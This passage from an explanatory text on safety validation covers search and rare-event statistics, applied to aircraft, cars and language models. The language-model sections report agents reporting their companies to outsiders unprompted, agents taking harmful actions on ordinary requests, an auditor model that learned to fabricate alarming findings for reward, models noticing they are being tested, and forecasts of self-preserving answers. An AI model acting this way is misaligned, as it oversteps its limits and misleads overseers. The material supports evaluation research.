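It then finds the most likely daily changes in the other assets, given that fall, and draws many random paths around them. In the median path, European government bonds gained 2% over the 63 days and the one-year Italian interest rate barely changed.

A bank sometimes has more reason to worry about an unlikely scenario than the most likely one. When Sparviero and Viola imposed an 11% fall in European government bonds, European shares rose by 12% in the median path, because shares and bonds had often moved in opposite directions in the data. In the worst 5% of paths, shares fell by at least 22%, and those paths matter more to a bank that owns both.

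One version of the method reuses real days on which the chosen asset moved by about the right amount, so it doesn't have to assume a bell curve. Such days are rare, so the method draws the same ones repeatedly and the paths vary too little.

### The worst loss within a plausibility limit

The bank can instead look for the largest loss among all scenarios within a Mahalanobis distance *k* of normal conditions. If the loss is a weighted sum of the falls in each variable, with weights **w** and covariance matrix Σ, there is an exact answer:

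worst loss = *k*√(**w**ᵀΣ**w**)

The scenario that causes it, measured from normal conditions, is:

**x** = −*k*Σ**w** ÷ √(**w**ᵀΣ**w**)

Suppose two variables, A and B, each have a variance of 1, a correlation of 0.8 and a weight of 1. Then **w**ᵀΣ**w** = 1 + 1 + 2 × 0.8 = 3.6, whose square root is about 1.897. With *k* = 3.16, the worst scenario is a fall of 3 in each variable, which causes a loss of 6.

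The same formula also gives the distance of the most plausible scenario that makes the bank fail, which is the loss at which it fails divided by 1.897.

If only A causes losses, the worst loss within the same limit is 3.16. B still falls by 2.53 in that scenario, although this costs the bank nothing. If B held steady, the same fall in A would be less plausible, so A couldn't fall as far within the limit.

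No scenario within the limit can cause a larger loss than the formula gives. If the bank can survive a loss of 6, only scenarios beyond a distance of 3.16 can break it. With two variables that follow a bell curve, such scenarios occur on about 0.7% of days.

The share of payments that a fraud system blocks isn't a weighted sum, so the formula would miss a failure that happens only when travel spending falls by itself. The tester has to run the system to find such cases. Trying every combination is impractical, since ten variables with ten possible values each give ten billion of them, even if no variable changes from hour to hour.

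### Adaptive stress testing

*Adaptive stress testing* builds a scenario one step at a time and learns from earlier attempts. *Adaptive Stress Testing* (Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues, 2018) runs the system under test inside a simulator, where a search algorithm controls the random events around the system, called *disturbances*. For the payment system, a disturbance might be the number of customers who start shopping online in the next hour, or a delay in the purchase records.

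1. The simulator returns to a fixed starting state.
2. The algorithm chooses a disturbance.
3. The simulator moves forward one step and the system responds.
4. The algorithm receives a numerical reward.
5. Steps 2 to 4 repeat until there is a breach or time runs out. The algorithm then starts a new run, favouring choices that earned higher rewards before.

This makes the search a *Markov decision process*, in which the next state depends only on the current state and the latest choice. Reinforcement learning, which improves choices through trial and error, can then search for the sequence of choices with the highest total reward.

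The reward has to favour breaches, especially likely ones. *The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation* (Koren, Corso and Kochenderfer, 2020) gives a reward of zero for reaching a breach and a large penalty if time runs out first. The penalty can grow with the distance from a breach. The reward at every other step is roughly the logarithm of the disturbance's probability, which is more negative for less likely disturbances. Adding these logarithms is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities, so the total reflects the likelihood of the whole scenario.

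The table shows four runs of the payment system. The penalty for running out of time is 10,000 points, plus 1,000 for each percentage point below the 5% limit.

| Probabilities of the three disturbances | Payments wrongly blocked | Total reward |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 2% | −13,002 |
| 0.2, 0.2, 0.5 | 4% | −11,004 |
| 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 | 6% | −6.9 |
| 0.5, 0.5, 0.0001 | 9% | −10.6 |

The run that blocks 4% scores higher than the one that blocks 2%, which guides the algorithm toward a breach before it has found one. The 6% breach scores higher than the 9% one because the disturbances that cause it are 40 times as likely. The reward doesn't depend on how far a run exceeds the limit, so a tester looking for the most severe failures should raise the limit and search again.

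Lee and colleagues choose disturbances by *Monte Carlo tree search*, which records the results of earlier choices as a branching tree. At each point, the algorithm picks the known disturbance with the highest value of:

average total reward + *c*√(ln *N* ÷ *n*)

Here *N* is the number of times the algorithm has reached that point, *n* is the number of times it has tried that disturbance there, and *c* sets how much it explores. The second term is larger for disturbances the algorithm has rarely tried, which keeps it from settling too early on a promising one. The algorithm also adds new disturbances gradually. With the study's settings, it would have tried about 25 different disturbances at a point it had visited 100 times.

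Many simulators don't expose their internal state. Lee and colleagues handle this by having the algorithm choose only the seed for the simulator's random numbers at each step. Replaying the same seeds returns the simulator to the same point, as in deterministic simulation, and the tester doesn't need to see the system's code.

### Near-collisions between aircraft

Lee and colleagues tested prototypes of ACAS X, which the US Federal Aviation Administration was developing to replace an older collision-avoidance system called TCAS. Both systems tell pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft comes too close. A breach was a near-collision, meaning that two aircraft came within 500 feet of each other horizontally and 100 feet vertically.

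The search found near-collisions in 18 of 100 two-aircraft encounters and 25 of 100 three-aircraft ones. Random simulation, given the same computing time, found none in the two-aircraft encounters.

Most of the two-aircraft failures needed an unlucky combination of events. In one, the aircraft crossed in altitude during the five seconds a pilot took to respond, so the pilot began climbing towards the other aircraft from below. In some three-aircraft cases, the system instructed all three to climb at the same rate, which brought them closer together without separating them vertically. The developers already knew about this problem and were working on it.

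The 18% figure is a poor measure of how often ACAS X fails, because the researchers started with dangerous encounters and then searched for the worst way each could develop. In ordinary simulations of nearly six million encounters, a later version had a near-collision in about one in 5,700.

A second form of the method looks for scenarios in which one system fails and another doesn't. It runs both in parallel with the same seeds and rewards a breach in the first while penalising one in the second. From 2,700 starting encounters, Lee and colleagues kept the ten highest-scoring paths for each, or 27,000 in total. In 28 of them, ACAS X had a near-collision and TCAS did not. When they reversed the roles, they found 39 paths on which only TCAS failed.

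The 28 paths came from 10 starting encounters and the 39 from 22, so each set contains fewer independent failures than paths. The comparison still agrees with other simulations that found ACAS X safer. It also revealed a drawback of the new design, which waits longer before alerting pilots. The delay reduces unnecessary alarms, but in one case ACAS X warned too late about a rapidly climbing aircraft that TCAS had handled.

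Developers can use the same method to check whether an update has introduced new failures. *SEABench* (2026) applies a similar method to AI agents that update themselves as they work. It searches for tasks on which the updated agent behaves unsafely while a copy without the updates stays safe. A judge model then checks whether an update caused the difference.

### Unavoidable crashes and repeated failures

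A search that rewards any crash tends to find useless ones. *Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation* (Corso, Du and colleagues, 2019) simulated cars approaching a crosswalk, with the search algorithm controlling the pedestrians' movements and the errors in the cars' sensors. In a test with two cars and two pedestrians, all 25 failures the algorithm returned involved a pedestrian walking too close to a car that had already stopped.

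The researchers added a reward for failures whose paths differed from those already found. In four of the next 25 failures, the car didn't brake enough for a pedestrian, and in six, the second car followed too closely. The pedestrian was still at fault in the other 15.

In a separate experiment with one car and one pedestrian, they counted a crash only if the car had driven improperly under Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, a set of rules that would prevent all collisions if everyone followed them. In most of the crashes the search found, the car broke the rules for more than a quarter of the run. In one, sensor errors kept the car from stopping when the pedestrian stepped out.

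However, blame is a poor guide to whether a crash was avoidable. In Waymo's replays of fatal crashes, its software avoided most of those that another driver had started. A search limited to crashes that are the car's fault could miss cases where better driving would have saved someone. A tester could instead exclude a crash only if a reference driver with good reactions couldn't have avoided it.

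Koren and colleagues warn that the method needs accurate models of everyone in the scenario. The aircraft simulator, for example, left out the early warnings that alert pilots to nearby traffic, so it overstated the already small chance of a sudden climb or descent towards another aircraft. An error in a simulator can do more harm in a search than in random testing, because the algorithm will exploit any error that leads to a breach. As with generated scenarios, the best check is to recreate the failure with real data, or else in a separately built simulator.

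The algorithm can also get stuck on one kind of failure because small changes to that failure all lower the reward. Starting several searches from different conditions makes this less likely.

### Automated searches of language models

For a language model, a disturbance can be almost any message, document or tool response, and nobody can say how likely each one is. Most automated searches therefore use one language model to generate scenarios and another to judge the results.

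Anthropic released a tool of this kind, Petri, in October 2025. A researcher writes a short instruction on what to investigate. An "auditor" model then plays the users, invents a workplace, and simulates the tools and their responses. It can go back to an earlier point in the conversation and try something else. When it finishes, a "judge" model scores the transcript for behaviours such as deception.

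Anthropic used Petri to test 14 models with 111 instructions. Some models, acting as agents inside fictional companies, tried to report apparent wrongdoing to outsiders. The researchers then changed one part of the scenario at a time. GPT-5's average score for this behaviour fell from about 0.25 to below 0.05 when its instructions no longer gave it freedom to act independently. Some models also tried to report a company for putting clean water into the ocean, which suggests they were responding to the pattern of the story more than to any harm.

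Models often notice that such scenarios are artificial. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) added more realistic instructions and a classifier that makes the auditor rewrite implausible steps. Together, these changes reduced how often Claude models mentioned being tested, by a median of 47.3%. Some models also took less initiative, apparently because the opportunities to misbehave had become subtle enough to miss. A lower score after such a change may therefore mean only that the test has become weaker.

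Mitchell (2026) reports in *Anthropic hands Petri AI test tool to Meridian Labs* that Meridian Labs, a nonprofit evaluation group, took over Petri's development in May 2026. According to Anthropic, version 3.0 can run a model with the real instructions and surrounding software it would have in use. It also connects to Bloom, which examines one chosen behaviour in more depth.

#### Harm from ordinary requests

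An agent that operates a computer can do damage even when the user asks for something harmless. *When Benign Inputs Lead to Severe Harms* (Jones, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents AutoElicit, a system that searches for such cases. In one example, a user wanted a restricted account for remote access, and the agent turned on password logins for the whole machine.

AutoElicit starts with an ordinary task and has a language model propose a harm that could plausibly result, along with a small change to the wording that makes the harm more likely. Judge models reject unrealistic requests and requests for the harm itself. The agent then carries out the task on a simulated computer. If nothing goes wrong, the language model rewrites the request based on what happened, up to ten times. The realism check takes the place of the probabilities used in adaptive stress testing, but it doesn't estimate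 how often a user would send such a request.

The researchers produced 361 starting requests from 66 tasks. For Claude Haiku 4.5 and another agent, they counted only tasks that had caused no harm in five ordinary runs. The search found harmful behaviour for up to 72.5% of Haiku's starting requests involving the operating system and 60.8% of those involving several applications. In a smaller sample, the more capable Claude Opus 4.5 failed on 85.0% and 86.7% of these requests, respectively. Between 69% and 86% of the successful searches needed at least one rewrite, so testing only the starting requests would have missed most of these failures.

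Human reviewers agreed with 79.5% of the failures they checked and 98% of the passes. If the same error rates applied to Haiku's 72.5% failure rate, the corrected figure would be about 58%. That is still high, but the difference shows why people should read the transcripts before reporting a result.

The failures often carried over to other agents. The researchers took 117 altered requests that human reviewers had confirmed as harmful and tried each one three times on each of seven other agents. Depending on the agent, 35% to 54% of the requests caused harm at least once. Testers can therefore reuse requests found in an earlier search as a first check on a new system, which takes less work than running a new search.

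#### Finding different kinds of mistakes

*ProbeLLM* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) uses Monte Carlo tree search to find questions that language models answer incorrectly. The search switches between exploring new topics and making small changes to earlier questions. It uses only questions whose answers it can check, for example by running code or searching the web.

Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, got 71% to 90% of the generated questions wrong, depending on the subject, compared with 38% to 67% of the questions from an earlier search tool. Since the search looks for hard questions, these rates don't measure the model's general accuracy.

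The researchers group mistakes by how the model went wrong as well as by topic, to avoid counting one weakness many times. Llama's mistakes on existing tests formed four groups, and the mistakes found by the search formed 19. About 37% of the mistakes from the search didn't fit into any group, so engineers would still have to examine many individually.

#### Auditors that invent problems

Rosu and Wang (2026), in *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning*, trained a model to find hidden behaviours that they had planted in other models' instructions. When they rewarded it simply for concerning results or for naming the planted behaviour, it learned to manufacture alarming findings or state conclusions it hadn't established. As with the pedestrian who walks up to a stopped car, the model could earn the reward without doing what the reward was meant to encourage.

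Results improved when a judge compared two investigations of the same model and rewarded the better one. Half the training cases contained nothing to find, which taught the auditor not to raise false alarms. A version of Claude Haiku 4.5 trained this way scored 72.7 for audit quality, compared with 68.0 for the larger Claude Opus 4.6.

*Audit tools of the trade* (2026) warns that the findings can also depend on what the auditor knows beforehand, so testers should save the auditor's background material along with the transcript. Testers can rely less on judge models in some settings, such as the multiplayer games described in *Fig* (2026), where a program can use the rules to check some of the players' behaviour.

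### What a search proves

A failure found by a search proves the system can fail, provided the scenario is possible and the failure is real. A language model may behave differently on the next attempt, so the tester should first run the same scenario many times and report how often the model fails.

The share of searches that find a failure depends on how many attempts each search makes. If each attempt has an independent 10% chance of finding a failure, a search of ten attempts will find at least one about 65% of the time. A search may also keep returning to one weakness even if that weakness is rare in real use. *CART* (2026), which compares adaptive searches with fixed tests of language models, makes this point about how its own search divided its attempts.

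A model's overall rate of misbehavior also depends on the mix of scenarios. Suppose a model misbehaves in 40% of audits about company wrongdoing and in no others. If 10 of 100 audits concern wrongdoing, its overall rate is 4%, and if 20 do, the rate is 8%. Anthropic says the mix in Petri is largely arbitrary, so Petri's scores are mainly useful for comparing models on the same set of scenarios.

**A search that finds no failures doesn't give a failure rate either.** The rule of three requires independent samples drawn from real operating conditions, whereas a search chooses each attempt based on the previous ones. When Lee and colleagues found no near-collision in an encounter, they couldn't tell whether none was possible or the algorithm had missed one. For this reason, *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Corso, Moss and colleagues, 2020) treats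 finding failures and estimating their probability as separate tasks.

The algorithm may not have found the most likely failure. Even if it has, the total risk can be much larger than the probability of that failure, because many unlikely failures can add up. Ten thousand separate failures, each with a probability of one in a million, have a combined probability of 1%.

When a search finds no failures, a tester can better judge how far to trust that result by planting known faults in copies of the system and running the same search on them. A search that finds 18 of 20 planted faults deserves more trust than one that finds three. However, real faults may be harder to find than planted ones. Rosu and Wang point to a recent benchmark on which existing auditing systems largely failed to expose hidden behaviours in models that researchers had hardened against discovery.

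## Estimating how often a rare failure will occur

A search can show that a system fails without showing how often. The simplest way to estimate the rate is to draw scenarios at random from realistic conditions, run the system on each, and divide the number of failures by the number of runs. Statisticians call this the *Monte Carlo method*. Its estimates are correct on average, but it is very slow when failures are rare.

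### Why plain sampling takes so long

If a failure has probability *p* and the tester makes *N* independent runs, the typical error, as a fraction of *p*, is:

relative error = √((1 − *p*) ÷ (*Np*))

*Subset Simulation Method for Rare Event Estimation* (Zuev, 2015) applies this to a failure with a probability of 1 in 10,000. Reaching a relative error of 10% takes about a million runs, which would contain about 100 failures. The accuracy depends almost entirely on the number of failures. Ten failures give an error of about 32%, whether they come from a thousand runs or a billion.

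The hypothetical payment system passes if it has no more than one breach day in ten years, or about 1 in 3,650. Measuring that rate to within 10% would take about 365,000 simulated days, which is 1,000 years of payments. (The rule of three asks for only 30 clean years because it gives an upper limit and not an estimate.)

Plain sampling works just as well for complicated scenarios, because its error formula doesn't depend on how many variables a scenario has. Zuev notes that engineers often use it to check faster methods. To make failures common enough for this check, a tester could temporarily lower the limit on wrongly blocked payments from 5% to, say, 3%. If the system exceeds 3% on one day in 100, about 10,000 runs are enough to estimate that one-in-100 rate to within 10%, and a faster method should give the same answer.

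### Importance sampling

Importance sampling runs dangerous scenarios more often than they occur and then gives each failure a smaller weight to compensate. Suppose a scenario *x* has probability *p*(*x*) in real use and *q*(*x*) in the test. The estimate from *n* runs is:

estimated failure rate = (1 ÷ *n*) × Σ *h*(*xᵢ*) × *p*(*xᵢ*) ÷ *q*(*xᵢ*)

Here *h* is 1 if the system fails and 0 if it doesn't.

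Suppose online shopping surges on 0.1% of days. The payment system breaches on 10% of those days and never on other days, so its true breach rate is 1 in 10,000. The tester doesn't know this rate but suspects that surges are dangerous, and simulates 1,000 days, half of them with a surge.

| Kind of day | Real frequency | Frequency in the test | Weight (*p* ÷ *q*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surge | 0.1% | 50% | 0.002 |
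| Ordinary | 99.9% | 50% | 1.998 |

About 50 of the 500 surge days will be breaches, which gives an estimate of 50 × 0.002 ÷ 1,000 = 0.0001, the correct answer. The relative error is about 14%, and plain sampling would need roughly 526,000 runs to reach the same error.

The method can give misleading estimates if the tester has suspected only some of the causes of failure. Suppose the system also breaches on one ordinary day in 20,000 for an unrelated reason, making the true rate 1.5 in 10,000. The test includes only 500 ordinary days, so it has a 2.5% chance of catching this second problem. If it catches one such breach, that breach has a weight of 1.998 and raises the estimate to about 21 in 10,000, which is 14 times the true rate. Otherwise, the estimate stays near 1 in 10,000, a third too low. Almost every individual test is therefore misleading, even though the average over many repetitions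 is correct.

Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, call this problem under-coverage. Testers often check for unstable weights by calculating the *effective sample size* (Σ*w*)² ÷ Σ*w*², where *w* is the weight of each failure. A low value means that a few failures dominate the estimate. But the calculation includes only failures that the test has found, so it can't detect under-coverage. For example, 50 surge breaches with equal weights give an effective sample size of 50, which looks fine even though the test has missed a third of the risk.

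In theory, the best plan is to sample only failures, in proportion to how often each one really occurs. Every failure would then have the same weight and the estimate would have no error at all. Nobody can do this without already knowing the answer, but the *cross-entropy method* tries to get close. Corso and colleagues describe it as a loop:

1. Choose a sampling distribution with adjustable settings, and start it close to real conditions.
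2. Draw some scenarios and keep the failures. If there are too few, keep the worst 1% to 20% instead.
3. Change the settings to make the kept scenarios as likely as possible, weighting each one by *p* ÷ *q*.
4. Repeat until the kept scenarios are real failures.

Suppose the size of a surge follows a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and the system breaches when a surge exceeds 3.72, which happens with a probability of 1 in 10,000. If the tester keeps the worst 10% of samples each time and adjusts only the average, the average moves to about 1.8, then 3.3, then 4.0, where about 60% of the samples are breaches. The tester can then draw a fresh set of samples and calculate the weighted breach rate.

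Researchers have used the cross-entropy method on aircraft collision-avoidance systems and automated vehicles. Its weakness is that it depends on the distribution chosen in the first step. A single bell curve can't cover two very different ways of failing, so the method may find one and miss the other.

### Subset simulation

*Subset simulation* estimates the probability of a rare failure from the probabilities of a series of more common events that lead to it. Siu-Kui Au and James Beck developed it to estimate how likely tall buildings and bridges are to fail in earthquakes. A probability of 1 in 10,000 is hard to measure directly, but it equals 1/10 × 1/10 × 1/10 × 1/10, and a tester can measure each 1-in-10 probability with a modest number of runs.

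For the payment system, the tester starts with 1,000 random days and ranks them by the share of genuine payments blocked. The worst 100 days set the first limit. The tester then makes small random changes to those 100 days to produce 900 more that also exceed the limit, ranks all 1,000 again, and repeats. The limits might look like this:

| Step | Payments wrongly blocked | Share of samples above this | Probability so far |
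|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.8% | 1 in 10 | 1 in 10 |
| 2 | 2.7% | 1 in 10 | 1 in 100 |
| 3 | 3.8% | 1 in 10 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 4 | 5% | 1 in 10 | 1 in 10,000 |

The procedure stops once at least a tenth of the samples are breaches. This final fraction is rarely exactly a tenth, so the estimate uses its actual value. If 240 of the final 1,000 samples were breaches after three earlier steps of one in ten, the estimate would be 0.1³ × 0.24, or 2.4 in 10,000.

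The algorithm always accepts a small change that makes a variable more likely, but accepts a less likely value only some of the time. If it accepted every new day above the limit, the sample would fill up with days that almost never happen. The chance of accepting a less likely value is its probability divided by the old value's. For a variable on a standard bell curve, this ratio is 0.32 for a move from 2 to 2.5, so the algorithm accepts the move 32% of the time. If the new day then falls below the current limit, the algorithm rejects it and counts the old day again.

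The four steps take 1,000 + 3 × 900 = 3,700 runs. If all the samples were independent, the relative error would be about 19%, and plain sampling would need about 278,000 runs to match that error. The actual saving in runs is smaller because each new day resembles the one it came from. *Efficient rare event estimation for multimodal and high-dimensional system reliability* (2025) describes these dependent samples as a drawback of the method, and combines the method with importance sampling.

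The rarer the failure, the fewer samples subset simulation needs relative to plain sampling. In one of Zuev's examples, a failure had a known probability of 1 in 10 billion. Subset simulation estimated it at 1.58 in 10 billion from 9,100 samples. Plain sampling with the same number of samples would almost certainly have found no failures and given an estimate of zero.

That example was easy in one respect, since all the failures lay in the same direction. Like a search, subset simulation can get stuck on one kind of failure and miss others, so the tester should repeat it from new random days and compare the estimates.

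Subset simulation also needs a measure of how close each run came to failing. The payment system has an obvious one. But an AI agent that either deletes a customer's files or doesn't may give no useful warning beforehand, in which case its runs can't be ranked by how close they came to failure.

### Rare crashes in vehicle tests

*Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (Feng, Sun and colleagues, *Nature*, 2023) uses importance sampling to estimate how often an automated car would crash. In the simulator, the surrounding cars mostly drive as people do. At certain moments, a neural network sets the probability that one of them makes a dangerous move, such as cutting in front of the car under test.

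Each choice changes the weight of the whole drive. If human drivers would cut in 0.1% of the time in some situation and the simulated driver does so 20% of the time, cutting in multiplies the drive's weight by 0.001 ÷ 0.2 = 0.005. The network's reward favours moves that make the final estimate less variable, whereas the reward in adaptive stress testing favours reaching a likely failure.

Ordinary reinforcement learning got stuck on a simpler version of this problem, because almost every moment of driving is uneventful and gives the network no information about crashes. Feng and colleagues removed those moments from the training data and joined the dangerous ones together. On a two-lane highway, this removed 99.78% of the time steps.

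Plain simulation needed 190 million drives to estimate the crash rate over a 400-metre drive to within 30%. The new method needed 91,000 on average, about 2,100 times fewer. In the hostile traffic, the car crashed on about one drive in 310. After weighting, the estimated crash rate agreed with the rate of one in 6.3 million from plain simulation. This agreement is good evidence that the weights worked, and few studies of rare events can run enough plain simulations to make such a check.

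The same hostile traffic, without retraining, also made testing a second driving program about 1,000 times faster. The researchers then tried the method on two test tracks, where a real car drove among virtual ones. They needed 156 tests on the first track and 117 on the second, while plain sampling would have needed an estimated 25 million and 21 million to reach the same precision.

The study varied only the traffic and the road layout, so its crash rates don't account for rain, broken traffic lights and other hazards. Their accuracy also depends on how well the simulated drivers match real ones. If people cut in twice as often as in the driving data, crashes that start with someone cutting in will be about twice as common as estimated.

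Later work has tried to make the tests more adaptable. *Interactive Adversarial Testing of Autonomous Vehicles with Adjustable Confrontation Intensity* (2025) cites a follow-up on adaptive testing environments that also uses dense reinforcement learning, and a method that speeds up vehicle tests with adaptive Markov chain Monte Carlo. Subset simulation uses the same family of algorithms to make its small changes.

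### Rare answers from language models

A language model normally picks each word partly at random, so it can refuse a harmful request thousands of times and then comply. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) argues that some behaviour nobody saw during development will become prominent in deployment because people use these models so much.

*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) tested five small open models on 313 harmful queries. For each query, each model generated one answer using the most likely next word at every step, then 10,000 answers by normal random sampling. Another model judged whether each answer was harmful.

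| Model | Queries that failed on one answer | Queries that failed at least once in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

A query with a failure probability of 1 in 10,000 has a 63% chance of failing at least once in 10,000 answers, so the 74.0% for Llama-3.1-8B doesn't mean that most of its answers were harmful.

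By the same arithmetic, a judge that wrongly flagged one safe answer in 10,000 would make 63% of queries look like failures even if the model never failed. Angell and colleagues acknowledge that judges make mistakes, but the result for Olmo-3-7B suggests that these mistakes can't explain all the measured failures. If false alarms were equally common for every query and model, they could affect at most 17.9% of queries, far below the figures for both Llama models. However, a judge could make more mistakes on some models' answers than on others'.

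Sampling 10,000 answers to every query takes a lot of compute, so Angell and colleagues instead sample from a version of the model they have altered to fail more often. They weight each answer by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the altered one. If 200 of 500 answers are harmful and those 200 have an average weight of 0.00025, the estimated failure rate is 200 × 0.00025 ÷ 500, or 1 in 10,000.

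The altered model has to stay fairly close to the original, because small differences compound over a long answer. If the altered model makes each of 200 words 5% more likely, the whole answer becomes about 17,000 times more likely. The researchers use the cross-entropy method to choose among possible altered models, and test them on a tenth of the queries.

The estimates matched those from plain sampling but required 10 to 20 times fewer answers. The method also worked for ordinary queries that could lead a model to flatter the user or invent facts, and it helped most when those failures were rare.

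This check is weakest for the rarest failures. The reference figures came from 10,000 answers per query, so a query with a failure rate of 1 in 10,000 had a 37% chance of showing no failures. The researchers left queries that showed no failures out of the comparison. Even ten failures in 10,000 answers are consistent with a true rate from about 0.05% to 0.18%.

The method requires access to the model's internal parameters, which rules out most outsiders. The study covered only single answers from models that don't reason before replying. Angell and colleagues give a formula for longer conversations, but it requires a realistic simulated user and they haven't tested it.

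#### Failures rarer than one in a million

Angell's method needs examples of the failure to build and adjust the altered model, which is a problem if nobody has seen one. Yang and colleagues avoid needing examples by training a version of the model that is more likely to fail, using a signal that shows whether it is moving towards the failure. They tested this on two small models and more than 300 rare events, some with probabilities as low as 1 in a billion. The events included certain pieces of text appearing in the output, chosen because the researchers could calculate reliable reference probabilities for them.

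For text events rarer than 1 in 10 million, the method was on average more than 800 times as efficient as plain sampling, with training included. Its estimates were still imprecise. With 128 samples per estimate on the smaller model, 95% of estimates for these events fell within a factor of about 16 of the true probability, on average. An event with a probability of 1 in 100 million could therefore easily be estimated at 1 in 10 million or 1 in a billion.

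With that precision, a developer can tell whether to expect one failure a year or thousands a day, but not whether a system close to its pass mark has passed.

Yang and colleagues also tried the approach from *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, which explores rare outputs by repeatedly making local changes to text. The method found no events with probabilities below about 1 in 100,000. Rare outputs can be so different from one another that no series of small changes connects them. Subset simulation has the same difficulty with separate kinds of failure.

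In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (2026) apply a method closely related to subset simulation to the numbers a model computes internally, which can change more smoothly than text. They use it to estimate how often a random input would make a small model choose a particular word, for probabilities between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion.

The researchers found no single best method. Their own was usually more accurate when they penalised overestimates and underestimates about equally. An older method tended to overestimate, which made it the better choice when underestimates were much worse, as they often are in safety tests. Testers should decide how to weigh the two errors before comparing methods.

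Some methods also returned an estimate of exactly zero when they found no failures. Earlier researchers handled these zeros by using the true probabilities to adjust the estimates, but a developer testing a new system doesn't know those probabilities. Instead of reporting zero, the developer should state that the method found no failures and give the lowest rate it could have detected.

### Forecasting the worst of many queries

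The methods so far estimate failure rates for conditions that the tester can sample. A developer who has tested only 1,000 queries may also want to predict how bad the worst of 100,000 will be. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) makes this prediction using *extreme value theory*, the branch of statistics that engineers use to estimate the height of a once-in-a-century flood from a few decades of records.

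For each query, they first measure the probability *p* that the model gives a harmful answer. They convert it into a score:

*Q* = −ln(−ln *p*)

Higher probabilities give higher scores. The theory says that the highest values in large samples tend to follow one of three patterns. Jones and colleagues assume the one called the Gumbel distribution, in which the logarithm of the share of queries above a score falls in a straight line as the score rises. If a fraction 1/*n* of queries score above *Q*, then:

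ln(1/*n*) = *aQ* + *b*

Since ln(1/*n*) = −ln *n*, this rearranges to:

*Q* = −(ln *n* + *b*) ÷ *a*

The slope *a* is negative because high scores are rare. The paper mistakenly prints this last formula with a minus sign before *b*. The researchers fit the line to the ten highest scores in the test, extend it to a larger *n*, and convert the score back with *p* = e^(−e^(−*Q*)).

Suppose the top 1-in-100 query causes a failure with probability 0.000001 and the top 1-in-1,000 query with probability 0.0001. These two points give *a* ≈ −5.68 and *b* ≈ −19.52.

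| Query | −ln *p* | Score *Q* | Failure probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top 1 in 100 (measured) | 13.8 | −2.63 | 0.000001 |
| Top 1 in 1,000 (measured) | 9.2 | −2.22 | 0.0001 |
| Top 1 in 10,000 (forecast) | 6.1 | −1.81 | 0.002 |
| Top 1 in 100,000 (forecast) | 4.1 | −1.41 | 0.017 |

Each tenfold increase in the number of queries divides −ln *p* by 1.5. So a developer whose worst test query failed once in 10,000 attempts should expect the worst of 100,000 queries to fail about once in 60 attempts.

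The forecast is sensitive to the few points that determine the line. If the top 1-in-1,000 query had a failure probability of 0.0002 instead of 0.0001, the forecast for 1 in 100,000 would rise from 0.017 to 0.039. Using ten points reduces this sensitivity, but a single unusual query can still change the slope.

#### How accurate the forecasts were

Jones and colleagues tested this on older Claude models, using up to 100,000 generated queries on each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological topics. To save compute, they mostly measured the probability of one particular harmful statement per topic. When they used 900 queries to forecast the highest probability among 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value.

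Across all the test sizes tried, 72% of forecasts were within a factor of ten. The average error was 1.7 powers of ten, or a factor of about 50, so the remaining 28% must have missed by more than three powers of ten on average. Most forecasts were therefore useful, but a sizeable minority were badly wrong, and a developer has no obvious way to tell which.

The method underestimated the risk 34% of the time, so its forecast is not a reliable upper limit. A simpler method, which fitted a bell curve to all the scores, underestimated the risk 72% of the time, and its underestimates tended to be larger. Fitting only the highest scores worked better because typical queries contain little information about the worst ones.

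In a smaller experiment, the researchers sampled whole answers and checked them for useful information, which is closer to what a developer cares about. The average error was only 0.17 powers of ten, a factor of about 1.5. The method also forecast fairly well which instructions would lead a model to choose power-seeking or self-preserving answers to multiple-choice questions, though those answers may not match how the model would act on its own.

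Small risks can also add up across many queries even when no single query stands out. To forecast this total risk, Jones and colleagues combine the measured probabilities with those from the extended line:

chance of at least one failure = 1 − (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂)…(1 − *pₙ*)

The study's largest extrapolation was from 100 queries to 90,000, a factor of 900. A developer extrapolating from 1,000 test queries to a billion real ones would need a factor of a million. Extending the line in the worked example that far gives a predicted failure rate of 45% for the worst of the billion queries, but nobody has checked whether such a line stays straight over that range.

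Angell's method could improve these forecasts because importance sampling reduces the computation needed to measure the probability of every harmful answer. Jones and colleagues relied on one fixed statement because that measurement took too much computation.

### When the inputs change

All these estimates assume that future inputs will come from the same distribution as the tested ones. Feng and colleagues assume that traffic will resemble their driving data. Jones and colleagues draw their test and deployment queries from the same generated set, and say they did not study what happens when the two distributions differ.

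Angell and colleagues found that rewording a harmful query often changed a language model's estimated failure probability by several powers of ten, even though the rewordings kept the same meaning and weren't meant to trick the model. They had another model write 25 rewordings of each of 309 queries. For one question about making someone feel inferior because of their gender, Phi-4's estimated failure probability rose from 5 in a trillion to 1.5 in 1,000.

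The lower of those figures is far too small to check and could reflect under-coverage. But the researchers also sampled 100 fresh answers to each of 100 queries, using the original wording and then the rewording that looked most dangerous. The table gives the share of queries that produced at least one harmful answer.

| Model | Original wording | Most harmful rewording |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 11% | 61% |
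| Phi-4 | 5% | 31% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 17% | 64% |

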